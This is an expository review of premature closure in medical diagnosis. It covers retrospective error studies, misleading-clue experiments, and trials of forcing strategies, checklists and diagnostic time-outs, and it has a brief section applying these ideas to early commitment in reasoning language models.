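# Premature closure in reasoning models and whether forcing strategies help

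## Premature closure, forcing strategies and reasoning models

Premature closure means accepting a conclusion before the available or obtainable evidence warrants it. The term comes from research on medical diagnosis, where it describes a doctor who finds a plausible explanation for a patient's illness and stops looking. Medical educators have proposed remedies such as training about cognitive bias, planned pauses and checklists, and trials of these have given mixed results. Researchers now look for a similar failure in large language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and try similar remedies, often as instructions in the prompt.

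Clinical writers define premature closure differently. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2019) describes it as closing the diagnostic process before the doctor has gathered enough data. *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) describes it as a tendency to stop considering problems after finding an apparently adequate solution. The difference matters later because a doctor who already has all the available data can still make the second error, but not the first.

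Researchers also disagree about whether premature closure is a cognitive bias. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, notes that most people treat it as one. Al Essa and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, instead regard it as a consequence of physicians' confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, and blame the misleading information that produced the hypothesis.

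### The study of 100 diagnostic errors

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), by Graber, Franklin and Gordon, made premature closure the best-known cognitive cause of misdiagnosis. They collected 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists from voluntary reports, quality-assurance work and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. They reviewed the records of each case, interviewed the clinicians where possible, and listed everything that had contributed to the error.

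They sorted these factors into three groups: no-fault, system-related (such as poor communication or inefficient procedures) and cognitive. Seven cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, the team counted 548 system-related or cognitive factors, nearly six per case. System-related factors contributed to 65% of the cases and cognitive factors to 74%, so almost half the cases had both. The most common cognitive problem was faulty synthesis, in which the doctor put the information together badly. The single most common cause was premature closure, which the team defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

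With nearly six factors per case, premature closure can rarely have been the only cause. The causes may also vary with the setting. *Medical errors and role of premature closure* (2005), a clinician's blog post from the week after publication, notes that the cases came from five academic referral centres, where doctors probably had reasonable time with their patients. The blogger suggests that lack of time might account for most errors in a practice that allows five or ten minutes per visit.

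Hindsight is a more serious limit. The reviewers knew that each diagnosis had been wrong, and people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* raises this problem for all research of this kind. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, a web survey in which 37 physicians each read eight case workups and judged which biases were present. The physicians did not agree with one another, and they identified twice as many biases when the outcome implied an error. The 2005 collection also contains only errors, not cases in which doctors stopped just as early and were right, so it cannot show how often stopping early does harm.

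Reviewers may also have mistaken missing knowledge for premature closure. A doctor who has never learned about a disease will not consider it, and in the records this looks the same as ending the search too soon. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) raise this possibility about the 2005 data in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*. They gave 88 students eight computer-based cases of breathlessness, tracked every screen the students opened, and asked for a written explanation of each diagnosis. They attributed 40% of the 304 wrong diagnoses to missing knowledge or skills and 10% to premature closure. Students know less than internists, so the comparison is loose, but it remains unclear how much of what reviewers call premature closure is a lack of knowledge.

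### Anchoring, confirmation bias and search satisficing

Ely and colleagues describe a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, heart disease and metastatic ovarian cancer who came to a clinic short of breath. Four days earlier the clinic had treated her for a flare-up of the lung disease and sent her home. This time her wheezing cleared after two doses of an inhaled drug, but she still felt breathless. She turned out to have blood clots in her lungs.

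Her case shows how premature closure differs from related errors. Anchoring and confirmation bias are errors in weighing evidence. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a first hypothesis when later evidence arrives, such as remaining just as confident in the lung disease diagnosis after treatment had not relieved her. A doctor with confirmation bwould notice that her wheeze had cleared, which fits lung disease, but overlook the breathlessness that remained. Search satisficing and premature closure are errors in deciding when to stop. Search satisficing means ending the search once one diagnosis is found. The woman did have lung disease, and a doctor could be right about that and still miss the clots. Premature closure would be treating the question as settled and sending her home again.

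In practice, these biases tend to occur together. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) had two assessors review 70 simulated emergencies handled by first-year doctors. The assessors found search satisficing in 90% of sessions, premature closure in 78.6% and anchoring in 75.7%, and premature closure was associated with anchoring. Yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, so most of the sessions with premature closure must have ended in the right answer. *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, a review of 30 emergency-department cases, suggests that anchoring typically comes early in the sequence of biases, followed by search satisficing, premature closure and finally confirmation bias, though this order was reconstructed after the fact. Rates are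 also hard to compare between studies because the categories differ. Braun and colleagues, for example, counted confirmation bias as part of premature closure.

### When a quick conclusion is premature

A quick conclusion is premature only when evidence that is reasonable to obtain could plausibly overturn it. In an invented example, a patient's symptoms leave three possible diagnoses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A cheap test comes back positive, as it does in 10% of patients with A, 60% with B and 30% with C. To update the probabilities, we multiply each by the rate of positive results for that diagnosis, then divide by the sum of the three products, which is 0.22.

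| Diagnosis (invented example) | Before the test | Likelihood of a positive result | Product | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The leader changes from A to B. (The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

The same numbers show what the test is worth before anyone knows the result. A doctor who settles on A without testing is right for 70 patients in 100. With the test, 22 patients in 100 get a positive result, and the doctor diagnoses B, correctly for 12 of them. The other 78 get a negative result, and the doctor diagnoses A, correctly for 63. That makes 75 correct diagnoses instead of 70. Five more correct diagnoses per hundred patients probably justify a simple blood test, and stopping without it is premature. If the test requires surgery, stopping may be sensible.

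Suppose instead that positive results occur in 30% of patients with A, not 10%. A then remains the most likely disease even after a positive result, with a probability of 0.58 against 0.33 for B, so no result of this test can change the leading diagnosis. A doctor who skips the test has closed quickly but not prematurely, at least if the aim is only to name the most likely disease. If B is deadly and treatable, a one-in-three chance of B may be reason enough to treat it, and the test becomes worthwhile again.

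A premature conclusion can therefore still be correct. In the original example, the doctor who skips the cheap test closes prematurely but is right most of the time. A reviewer who sees only the patients with B will find a series of mistakes, and will probably remember the probability of B as higher than 0.20.

### Forcing strategies, time-outs and checklists

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, proposed a remedy in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). A forcing strategy is a rule or prompt that makes the reasoner take a set step, such as naming alternatives, before concluding. The idea comes from machine design. Some cash machines, for example, release the money only after the customer takes back the card, so that nobody leaves the card behind. Croskerry argued that clinicians could develop such rules through metacognition,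 meaning attention to their own thinking, and that teachers could pass them on.

Forcing strategies range from universal to generic to specific. The Rheumatologist, a rheumatology magazine, gives examples of generic and specific strategies. A generic strategy is to ask, for any patient, what the second most likely diagnosis is and which diagnosis the doctor must not miss. A specific one is to check thyroid function in every patient with a possible inflammatory muscle disease, because thyroid disease can also damage muscle.

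*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) ranks forcing functions by strength. Among the strongest is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. Cognitive forcing strategies are weaker than that or the cash machine, because they work only if the clinician consciously applies them. The paper also lists stopping rules, which determine when a doctor has enough information for a good decision, as an important kind of forcing function, but it could cite no published examples from medicine. The probability example calls for such a rule.

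A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which a clinician re-examines the working diagnosis. It is based on the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytic thinking. Intuition works well in familiar situations, but familiarity also breeds overconfidence, and a pause gives the clinician a chance to think analytically and overrule the first impression. Ely and colleagues suggest using it to ask why the illness could not be something else, or to imagine that the diagnosis has proved wrong and work out what the doctor missed. They also suggest asking whether anyone needs to make the diagnosis now. Sometimes treatment or admission can go ahead first, and the doctor can write "not yet diagnosed" in the record.

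Checklists give doctors something specific to do during the pause, and there are two main kinds. A general checklist sets out steps for any case: taking your own history, examining the patient with a purpose, testing the first hypotheses, pausing to reflect, and arranging follow-up. It guards against skipping steps that seem too obvious to need a reminder. A differential checklist is a ready-made list of possible diagnoses for a given complaint. (The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings.) Ely wrote such lists for 46 complaints, ordered them roughly by how common each condition is in primary care, and marked the diagnoses that doctors often miss or must not miss. The argument for these lists is that most diagnostic errors happen because the doctor never considered the right diagnosis. Ely and colleagues also describe a third, narrower type,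 which sets out the tests and pitfalls for a single condition such as an ankle injury.

The two main kinds of checklist address different causes of error. A general checklist tells a doctor to think of alternatives but does not supply any, so it can help only a doctor who knows the disease but hasn't considered it. A differential checklist lists possible diagnoses, so it can also help a doctor who has forgotten the disease. If much apparent premature closure is really due to missing knowledge, differential checklists should help more than general ones.

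When Ely and colleagues published their checklists, nobody had formally tested them in practice. A differential checklist prompted the blood test that led to the discovery of the breathless woman's clots, but Ely and colleagues warn against making much of this, because many other reviews of the lists had changed nothing and many had led to further tests with negative results. Preventing premature closure means accepting some negative tests, but this can turn into the opposite error, over-searching, in which a doctor pursues further explanations where none exists. Checklists are also hard to time, because diagnosis has no natural moment for a check like the one before an aircraft takes off. Chew and colleagues gave a four-question general checklist to doctors in a Malaysian emergency department. In group discussions, the doctors reported asking "what else could it be?" mainly when a case had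 not gone as expected, by which time they already had a reason for doubt.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the text before it, including its own output. If the model writes out intermediate steps before answering a hard question, called a chain of thought, it can build on them instead of having to do all the work while computing the first few tokens.

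At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for one, for instance by telling the model to work step by step. Developers then began to train models to produce one unprompted. In a common method, the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever kinds of reasoning led to correct answers. A language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering is called a reasoning model. The chain may run to thousands of words and often includes passages where the model tests an idea, rejects it and tries another.

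A reasoning model's written steps can resemble a doctor working through a differential diagnosis, but they may not determine its answer. The answer may be fixed after the first few lines, so that the alternatives the model goes on to discuss have no effect on it. When the final answer is fixed well before the written reasoning ends, this is called early commitment. Reading the text is not enough to detect it, so researchers interrupt the reasoning or examine the model's internal activity.

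### Two meanings of closure in models

Some people say that a model closes too early when it names a diagnosis even though the question leaves out a decisive fact. The model should instead ask for the fact, look it up or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Others mean that the model settles on an answer early in its reasoning, although the question contains everything it needs.

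The invented example can be given to a model with or without the test result. If the prompt describes the symptoms and mentions that the cheap test is available but gives no result, a model that simply answers "A" has closed on too little information, however long it reasoned first. If the prompt includes the positive result, the evidence favours B and there is nothing left to request. A model that then fixes on A in its opening lines and never gives the result its proper weight has closed prematurely. Early commitment is not a fault in itself, though, because a model that fixes on B just as early is right, and the rest of its chain is at worst wasted computation.

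A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for the other. An instruction to list rival diagnoses could help the model that overlooked the positive result, because it makes the model reconsider B alongside the evidence for it. The instruction does much less when the result is missing. The model can compare A, B and C at length, but their probabilities remain 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 until someone runs the test, so the list helps only if it leads the model to ask for the result or abstain. Training a model to abstain suits the prompt without the result, but may make the model refuse to answer when the result is present and the evidence supports an answer. An instruction to keep thinking can also do harm, since a model that settled early on B may abandon it.

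The two failures can still make each other worse when the reasoner also chooses what information to gather. In the experiment by Braun and colleagues, only the ultrasound scan of the heart could settle the case of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Students frequently skipped the scan, and 19 of the 28 who got the case wrong had missed an important piece of information. Some students skip a test because they do not know they need it. Others lack the information because they settled on a diagnosis early and the test then seemed irrelevant. A model can fail in the same way if it chooses its own searches or tests, but not if it answers a fixed exam question.

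## Medical students who meet a misleading clue early

Most evidence for premature closure comes from reviewers looking back at diagnoses they already know were wrong. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa and colleagues tried to observe it directly by planting misleading clues in written cases and timing how long medical students spent reading them.

Each clue was a salient distracting finding, a striking detail in a case that suggests a wrong diagnosis. The participants were 58 fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 cases based on real patients. Every case existed in three versions: without the clue, with the clue at the beginning and with the clue at the end. A student saw four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. (Researchers now test language models with paired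 cases built on a similar principle.)

The patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on three successive screens. Students moved through them at their own pace, then typed the most likely diagnosis. They could not order tests or ask questions, but the screens included everything relevant. The experiment therefore examines settling on a diagnosis early rather than gathering too little information.

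### The lawyer with abdominal pain

In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen, which he blames on losing clients and on his divorce. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether the disease is active. He smokes heavily, has drunk a lot of alcohol, has had a duodenal ulcer and has recently been impotent. On examination he has spider naevi (small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin), a liver with an irregular surface, slightly swollen ankles and very small testicles. His liver blood tests are abnormal.

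The patient has cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The distracting finding is his prostate cancer, and the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error related to it. Recurrence is reasonable to suspect, because cancer that had spread to the liver could also make its surface irregular and disturb the blood tests, and prostate surgery can cause impotence. But cancer does not readily explain the spider naevi, and a student who has settled on cancer by the second screen may skim past them. Reading slowly might prevent this, but it only helps students who know that spider naevi point to liver disease.

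### Reading time after the clue

Al Essa and colleagues tested two explanations of how a misleading early clue leads to error. One is premature closure, in which students accept the diagnosis the clue suggests and put less effort into whatever follows, so they should read faster. The other is that the clue makes two diagnoses compete, so students should read more slowly because they have to resolve the conflict. The team divided reading time by word count because the versions differed in length. Two experts marked each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

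| Position of the clue | Accuracy | Clue-related errors | Seconds per word, whole case | History | Physical examination | Laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 | 0.483 | 0.486 | 0.538 |
| Beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 | 0.434 | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| End | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 | 0.474 | 0.466 | 0.449 |

An early clue cut accuracy by more than half and more than doubled the errors related to that clue. Students also read these cases about 11% faster, saving roughly eight seconds on a 150-word case. The largest significant drop in reading time came in the physical examination, where the lawyer's spider naevi appear. Premature closure predicts this faster reading, whereas competition predicts slower reading.

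The late clue misled students almost as often as the early one, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Yet reading time with a late clue was not significantly lower than with no clue, which is unsurprising, since a student who meets the clue at the end has little left to skip. A clue can therefore mislead students without making them cut their reading short, so faster reading cannot fully explain the errors. The claim that only an early clue speeds up reading is also weaker than it looks, because the late-clue time falls exactly halfway between the other two and Al Essa and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between early and late.

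The researchers also compared averages across conditions, without reporting whether the students who read fastest were the ones who chose the wrong diagnosis. The timings cover only the three screens of case text, so they don't include any hesitation between cancer and cirrhosis while a student typed the answer, which would have shown the competition the researchers were looking for.

The instructions probably made premature closure more likely. Al Essa and colleagues asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and told them that "the first impression is often correct". The researchers acknowledge that this may have amplified the effect.

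Another difficulty is that students' accuracy was only 0.27 even without a clue, so in most cases they had no correct diagnosis to abandon. With an early clue, clue-related errors rose by 0.20 but accuracy fell by only 0.16, which suggests that some students exchanged one wrong answer for another.

Finally, Al Essa and colleagues concede that confirmation bias could also produce faster reading, if students kept reading but looked mainly for support for their first idea. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that experiments with written cases often cannot separate such mechanisms. They recommend asking participants for their hypotheses before and after the misleading cue, and letting them request further information to see whether they seek evidence against their favourite diagnosis.

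Faster reading may not be a fault. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022) gave 52 cardiology residents cases of chest pain. Residents who read the history first spent 40 seconds on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while those who saw the ECG first spent 64 seconds on it. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 0.75 and 0.74, so the history had apparently made the ECG easier to interpret. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that 117 residents spent less time on correct diagnoses (115 seconds) than on wrong ones (129 seconds). Reading time can therefore show that an early clue changed how students worked, but not that they stopped thinking too soon.

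### Whether the students were being irrational

Norman, who wrote a commentary on the experiment, raises a more basic objection. The researchers know the clue is misleading, but to the student it is one more piece of clinical information, and a rational person should change their mind in response to information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer's other findings favour cirrhosis over cancer by four to one, and that a history of prostate cancer is eight times as common in patients whose liver problem is cancer as in patients with cirrhosis. Multiplying the one-to-four odds of cancer by eight gives two to one in favour of cancer. A perfect reasoner would diagnose cancer and be wrong about this patient. Norman reports that the clue alone can produce this kind of shift in an AI model of Bayesian diagnosis run on the cirrhosis case.

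The order of the findings doesn't affect such a calculation, because multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a perfect reasoner would do equally badly with an early clue and a late one. The students' scores are compatible with this, since they did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but the results of an earlier experiment with the same three conditions are not. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam scored 0.43 on complex cases without a clue, 0.36 with a late clue and 0.18 with an early one. The difference between early and late was significant, and the late clue had no significant effect. Norman's argument can explain why a clue shifts a diagnosis, but not why the same clue lowered accuracy so much more when it came early. Perhaps the residents had often recognised the disease by the time a late clue appeared,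 while the students, who knew less, could still be swayed by it.

### A wrong diagnosis supplied in advance

Doctors often hear another doctor's opinion, which is a stronger influence than a stray detail. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such an opinion in a randomised trial with a patient simulator, a mannequin that had a pulse and was voiced by a physician. Unlike the students in the reading experiment, the participants had to ask for information.

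The 156 fourth-year students in Basel each examined the same patient, who was having a heart attack and complained of chest pain and breathlessness. He said his family doctor had sent him in. He told one group only that the doctor considered it an emergency, another that the doctor suspected a heart attack, and the third that the doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His other answers followed the same script for all three groups. Students had four minutes, except those given the wrong diagnosis, who had five so that they had time to check it.

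Of the students who heard no diagnosis, 48 of 52 (92%) recognised the heart attack, as did 49 of 52 (94%) who heard the right one. Only 14 of the 52 (27%) who heard the wrong diagnosis, embolism, recognised the heart attack, and 31 repeated the wrong diagnosis. The scoring was lenient, since mentioning a heart attack as a possibility counted as correct. The team then ran the trial with 44 physicians. Twenty of the 21 (95%) who heard no diagnosis were right, compared with 15 of the 23 (65%) who heard the wrong one. The researchers had planned for about 80 physicians but stopped at an interim analysis because the difference was already clear. Trials stopped early for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

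The students could easily have found the evidence against an embolism. When asked, the patient described a pressing pain that spread to his left elbow and neck, and said that his legs were not swollen and that breathing did not make the pain worse. Yet students who had heard the wrong diagnosis asked a median of seven questions, the same as those who had heard none, despite having an extra minute. Typically, only one of their questions or examinations was specific to embolism. Of these 52 students, 28 recognised the heart attack or ordered an ECG, compared with 51 of the 52 who had heard no diagnosis. It was reasonable to take the family doctor's opinion seriously, but premature to accept it when a few questions and a routine test could have overturned it.

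A suggested diagnosis does not always do this much harm. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, gave medical interns six referral letters, some of which proposed a diagnosis. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 0.46 with no suggestion and 0.51 with a wrong one. The suggestion made no significant difference to their confidence or speed, but it reduced the average number of alternatives they considered from 1.85 to 1.42. This may have done less harm than in the simulator because the letters already contained the clinical findings, so an intern who thought of fewer alternatives still saw the evidence for them. In the simulator, a student who did not think of a heart attack might never ask the question that would reveal it. But the letters also described different diseases, and accuracy varied so much between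 cases that a small study could easily miss an effect.

### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why some doctors resist a misleading clue and others do not. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) blame judgement and reasoning, and argue that gaps in knowledge are not a significant source of error. Croskerry and Campbell reviewed 30 cases for *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* and identified biases on 168 occasions but only five definite gaps in knowledge. In one of these five, a doctor did not know that prolonged vomiting can cause a rash on the head and neck, and attributed the rash to a dangerous infection. They believe that doctors far more often knew about the disease but failed to consider it.

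The reviewers applied unequal standards in those counts. They accepted a bias if it was probable, since nobody can observe one directly, but emphasised only definite gaps in knowledge. Hindsight is also a problem. In their defence, they argue that written cases leave out the fatigue, interruptions and uncertainty of real practice, so experiments with such cases may show little about how doctors make mistakes at work.

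The simulator trial gives their view some experimental support. The students knew enough to recognise a heart attack, because nearly all of those who heard no diagnosis recognised it. Among those who heard the wrong diagnosis, students who got the answer right and students who got it wrong scored similarly on a knowledge test. Students who knew that the character and spread of the pain are typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

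Mamede, Schmidt and Norman put more weight on knowledge. Mamede and Schmidt, who also co-authored the 2026 experiment, specifically mean knowing which findings distinguish diseases that look alike. The test in the simulator trial did not measure this, because students had to list the symptoms of a heart attack, not tell one from an embolism.

Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tested whether disease knowledge protects against availability bias in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. Availability bias means favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance after seeing a similar patient. They showed 62 residents cases of certain diseases, then asked them to diagnose new cases, four of which looked like the earlier ones but had other causes. Residents who knew the distinguishing findings well wrongly repeated an earlier diagnosis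 in an average of 0.35 of these four cases, against 0.97 for those who knew them less well. Both groups took about 79 seconds per case, so the better-informed residents did not succeed by thinking longer. Residents also spent slightly more time on cases that resembled an earlier one than on the others, 79.4 seconds against 75.6. This is the reverse of what Al Essa and colleagues found with early clues, and suggests that misleading information does not always make people hurry.

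Better-informed residents may differ from others in ways that the test did not capture, so a randomised experiment is more convincing. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues had 91 Brazilian residents spend up to two hours comparing look-alike diseases, listing the findings for and against each and checking their answers against those of experts. Each resident studied either causes of jaundice or causes of chronic diarrhoea. A week later, the researchers showed them a case designed to mislead them about one of the two groups of diseases. On new cases that resembled it, residents who had studied that group scored 0.40, against 0.24 for those who had studied the other. Everyone had practised the same method of comparison, so a better general habit of reasoning cannot explain the difference, which probably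 came from what the residents had learned about the particular diseases.

This is stronger evidence than a retrospective count of biases, although it comes from written cases and concerns a recent patient rather than a clue within the case. Habits of reasoning can still matter, since a doctor must also use the knowledge, and the students in the simulator often failed to. But the evidence suggests a limit to any forcing strategy that only asks for alternatives. A student who suspects that the lawyer's cancer has returned might, when prompted, name cirrhosis as an alternative and still choose cancer because they do not know what spider naevi mean.

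## Trials of bias training, slowing down and diagnostic time-outs

Medical educators promoted training in forcing strategies before anyone had good evidence that it reduces errors. *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled trial of this training in medical students.

### A seminar on two biases

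The participants were final-year students at McMaster University in Canada, who spent four weeks in emergency medicine in groups of 15 to 18. In the first week, the trained groups attended a 90-minute seminar modelled on Croskerry's teaching. An emergency physician explained search satisficing and availability bias. The students learned to monitor their own reasoning, work out which bias might be affecting it, and take a deliberate step to counter that bias. They then practised on cases that included an X-ray or an ECG, and discussed the answers. The control groups had the same 90 minutes for private study.

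The first eight rotations of students received the seminar and the next three served as controls, so assignment was not random. A redesign of the course then interrupted recruitment, which left 145 trained students and only 46 controls. The two groups also came from different years of the medical school, so a difference between the classes could hide an effect of the seminar or be mistaken for one.

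More than three weeks after the seminar, the students took a 48-question computer-based examination, in which six cases tested the training. Each case gave a detailed history and physical examination with an X-ray or an ECG, and students typed in the diagnosis or diagnoses they thought correct. The students had all the evidence in front of them, so the trial concerns stopping too early rather than gathering too little information.

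Two of the cases had a hidden second diagnosis. One X-ray showed a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated fingertip, and one ECG showed a heart attack and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Two other cases had an uncommon diagnosis that could be mistaken for a common one: a lung abscess for pneumonia, and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) for a heart attack. The last two, a child's broken elbow and a slow but otherwise normal heartbeat, had no second diagnosis.

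| Result | Trained students (145) | Controls (46) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the hidden second diagnosis | 52% | 48% |
| Identified it correctly, among those who searched | 54% | 48% |
| Gave the uncommon diagnosis | 45% | 45% |
| Reported a second diagnosis that did not exist | 64% | 77% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 45% for uncommon diagnoses also overstates the students' accuracy, because they could list more than one answer. About 97% of the trained students and 89% of the controls gave the common, incorrect diagnosis, which means many must have listed both it and the correct one.

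### Cases with nothing more to find

The cases with a single diagnosis guard against students doing well by always adding a second one. They show whether training helps students recognise when something is missing or merely makes them add diagnoses, which would be over-searching.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the success rates on cases that should stay open and cases that should be closed. If success means searching when there is a second diagnosis and stopping at one when there is not, the trained students succeeded in 52% of the first kind of case and 36% of the second, for a balanced accuracy of 44%. The controls succeeded in 48% and 23%, for a balanced accuracy of about 36%. A student who always added a second diagnosis would score 50%, as would one who never did.

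Both groups fell below 50% because they reported a second diagnosis more often when none existed. The choice of cases may partly explain this, since the growth plates in a child's elbow are easy to mistake for fractures. Still, the students were willing to look for a second diagnosis. They seem to have had trouble telling from an image whether there was one, which is a skill that a lesson about bias does not teach.

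The trained students reported fewer non-existent diagnoses, so the seminar did not make over-searching worse. They also identified the real diagnosis in these cases more often (77% versus 55%), which Sherbino and colleagues mention only in passing. The difference may reflect how the two classes differed to begin with, or the trained students' practice reading X-rays and ECGs during the seminar.

The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the four-point difference in searching is compatible with a true effect anywhere from 13 points worse to 21 points better. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a gain of ten points, which would be worthwhile for a 90-minute class.

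Students may also have forgotten the lesson after three weeks, although an earlier pilot by the same team found no benefit even immediately after teaching. The team also suggests that novices already work through a case slowly, feature by feature. If so, training against hasty intuition would have little to correct, and experienced doctors might benefit more.

### A forcing tool on the screen

In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019), O'Sullivan and Schofield tested the mnemonic SLOW as a prompt that appeared with every case, so participants could not forget it. S stands for "Sure?", L for "look", "lacking" and "link", O for considering the opposite, and W for the worst-case scenario.

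The researchers recruited medical students and doctors online, mainly from Britain and Ireland. A website randomly assigned them to solve ten short cases with or without the SLOW tool. Each case was designed to provoke a particular bias. After every case, the SLOW group had to complete an on-screen checklist before moving on. A visible clock counted upwards to create a sense of urgency, but there was no time limit.

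The SLOW group answered an average of 2.8 cases correctly, and the control group 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct answers with the tool to 0.45 more. This excludes the improvement O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for, which was ten percentage points, or one extra case in ten.

The sample is a serious weakness, however. The researchers had wanted 168 participants but could analyse only 76 of the 300 who began, though their tables list just 37 in each group. Most of the others left after one or two questions, and some typed nonsense to get through quickly. The volunteers who finished may not be typical, and the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Some cases were also too hard to reveal any benefit: only one participant in either group solved the case about base rates (how common a disease is).

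The tool did not slow people down much. The SLOW group took 1,472 seconds over the ten cases and the controls 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds per case that was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants just clicked through the checklist. If so, the trial tells us little about whether thinking again helps, though it shows how doctors may treat a compulsory prompt.

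The researchers also asked 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital to think aloud while solving the cases, the first five without the tool and the other 15 with it. Participants tended to classify a problem as soon as they recognised a pattern, for example mistaking a patient with a hidden infection for someone seeking drugs. They then interpreted everything else to fit that classification and rarely changed their minds. With the tool, they changed their minds slightly more often, and many went back to the beginning and reconsidered what kind of problem they were dealing with.

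Considering the opposite did not always lead to a better diagnosis, but it often led to a safer plan, because the doctor allowed for being wrong. The randomised trial counted only correct answers, so it could have missed this benefit. But O'Sullivan and Schofield judged for themselves which plans were safer, and they acknowledge that confirmation bias might tempt them to explain away the trial's result.

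### Whether slower diagnosis is more accurate

Both forcing strategies assume that doctors misdiagnose because they think too fast. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption more directly in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, with second-year residents from three Canadian medical schools. They told some residents to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% more time on each case but was no more accurate.

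Sherbino and Norman, who worked on both this trial and the seminar trial, doubt that hasty thinking causes most diagnostic errors. Their results count for more because others found the same. O'Sullivan and Schofield designed SLOW and expected it to work, but found no benefit either. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* also describes a trial in which emergency physicians and residents did no better when they worked slowly and without interruptions.

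Studies that only record how long doctors take are harder to interpret. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 residents were quicker when they were right. The study compared each resident's own cases, so this does not just reflect better doctors being faster. But residents rated the cases they got right as less complex, and doctors are likely to diagnose easy cases both quickly and correctly. The timings therefore cannot show how the same residents would have done with more time on the same cases. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment, residents took about as long over correct diagnoses as over incorrect ones.

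Doctors might instead slow down only for the cases that need it, if they can recognise them. The 117 residents could do this to some extent, as they were on average about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones. But the more confident residents were hardly more accurate than the others. Residents also wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, but the difference was not significant. If doctors pause only when they feel unsure, they will miss many of their errors and re-examine many correct diagnoses.

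However, some experiments have found that tight time limits reduce accuracy. Doctors may need a minimum amount of time, beyond which spending longer on the same information adds little.

### Time-outs with real patients

During a diagnostic time-out on a hospital ward, a doctor can question the patient again or order a scan, so the pause may correct a lack of information as well as a hasty judgement. A written test cannot capture any benefit from gathering this extra information.

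The strongest test of time-outs is the University of Iowa's *Diagnostic Time-Out*, a randomised trial in an emergency department and a same-day clinic. After taking the history and examining the patient, seven physicians paused to read aloud a differential checklist for the patient's complaint. Seven others worked as usual. The researchers counted an error when the diagnosis recorded at the visit differed meaningfully from the one a month later. Among 100 patients, the average error rate was 11.2% for physicians who paused and 17.8% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. A conclusive trial would have needed about 230 patients in each group.

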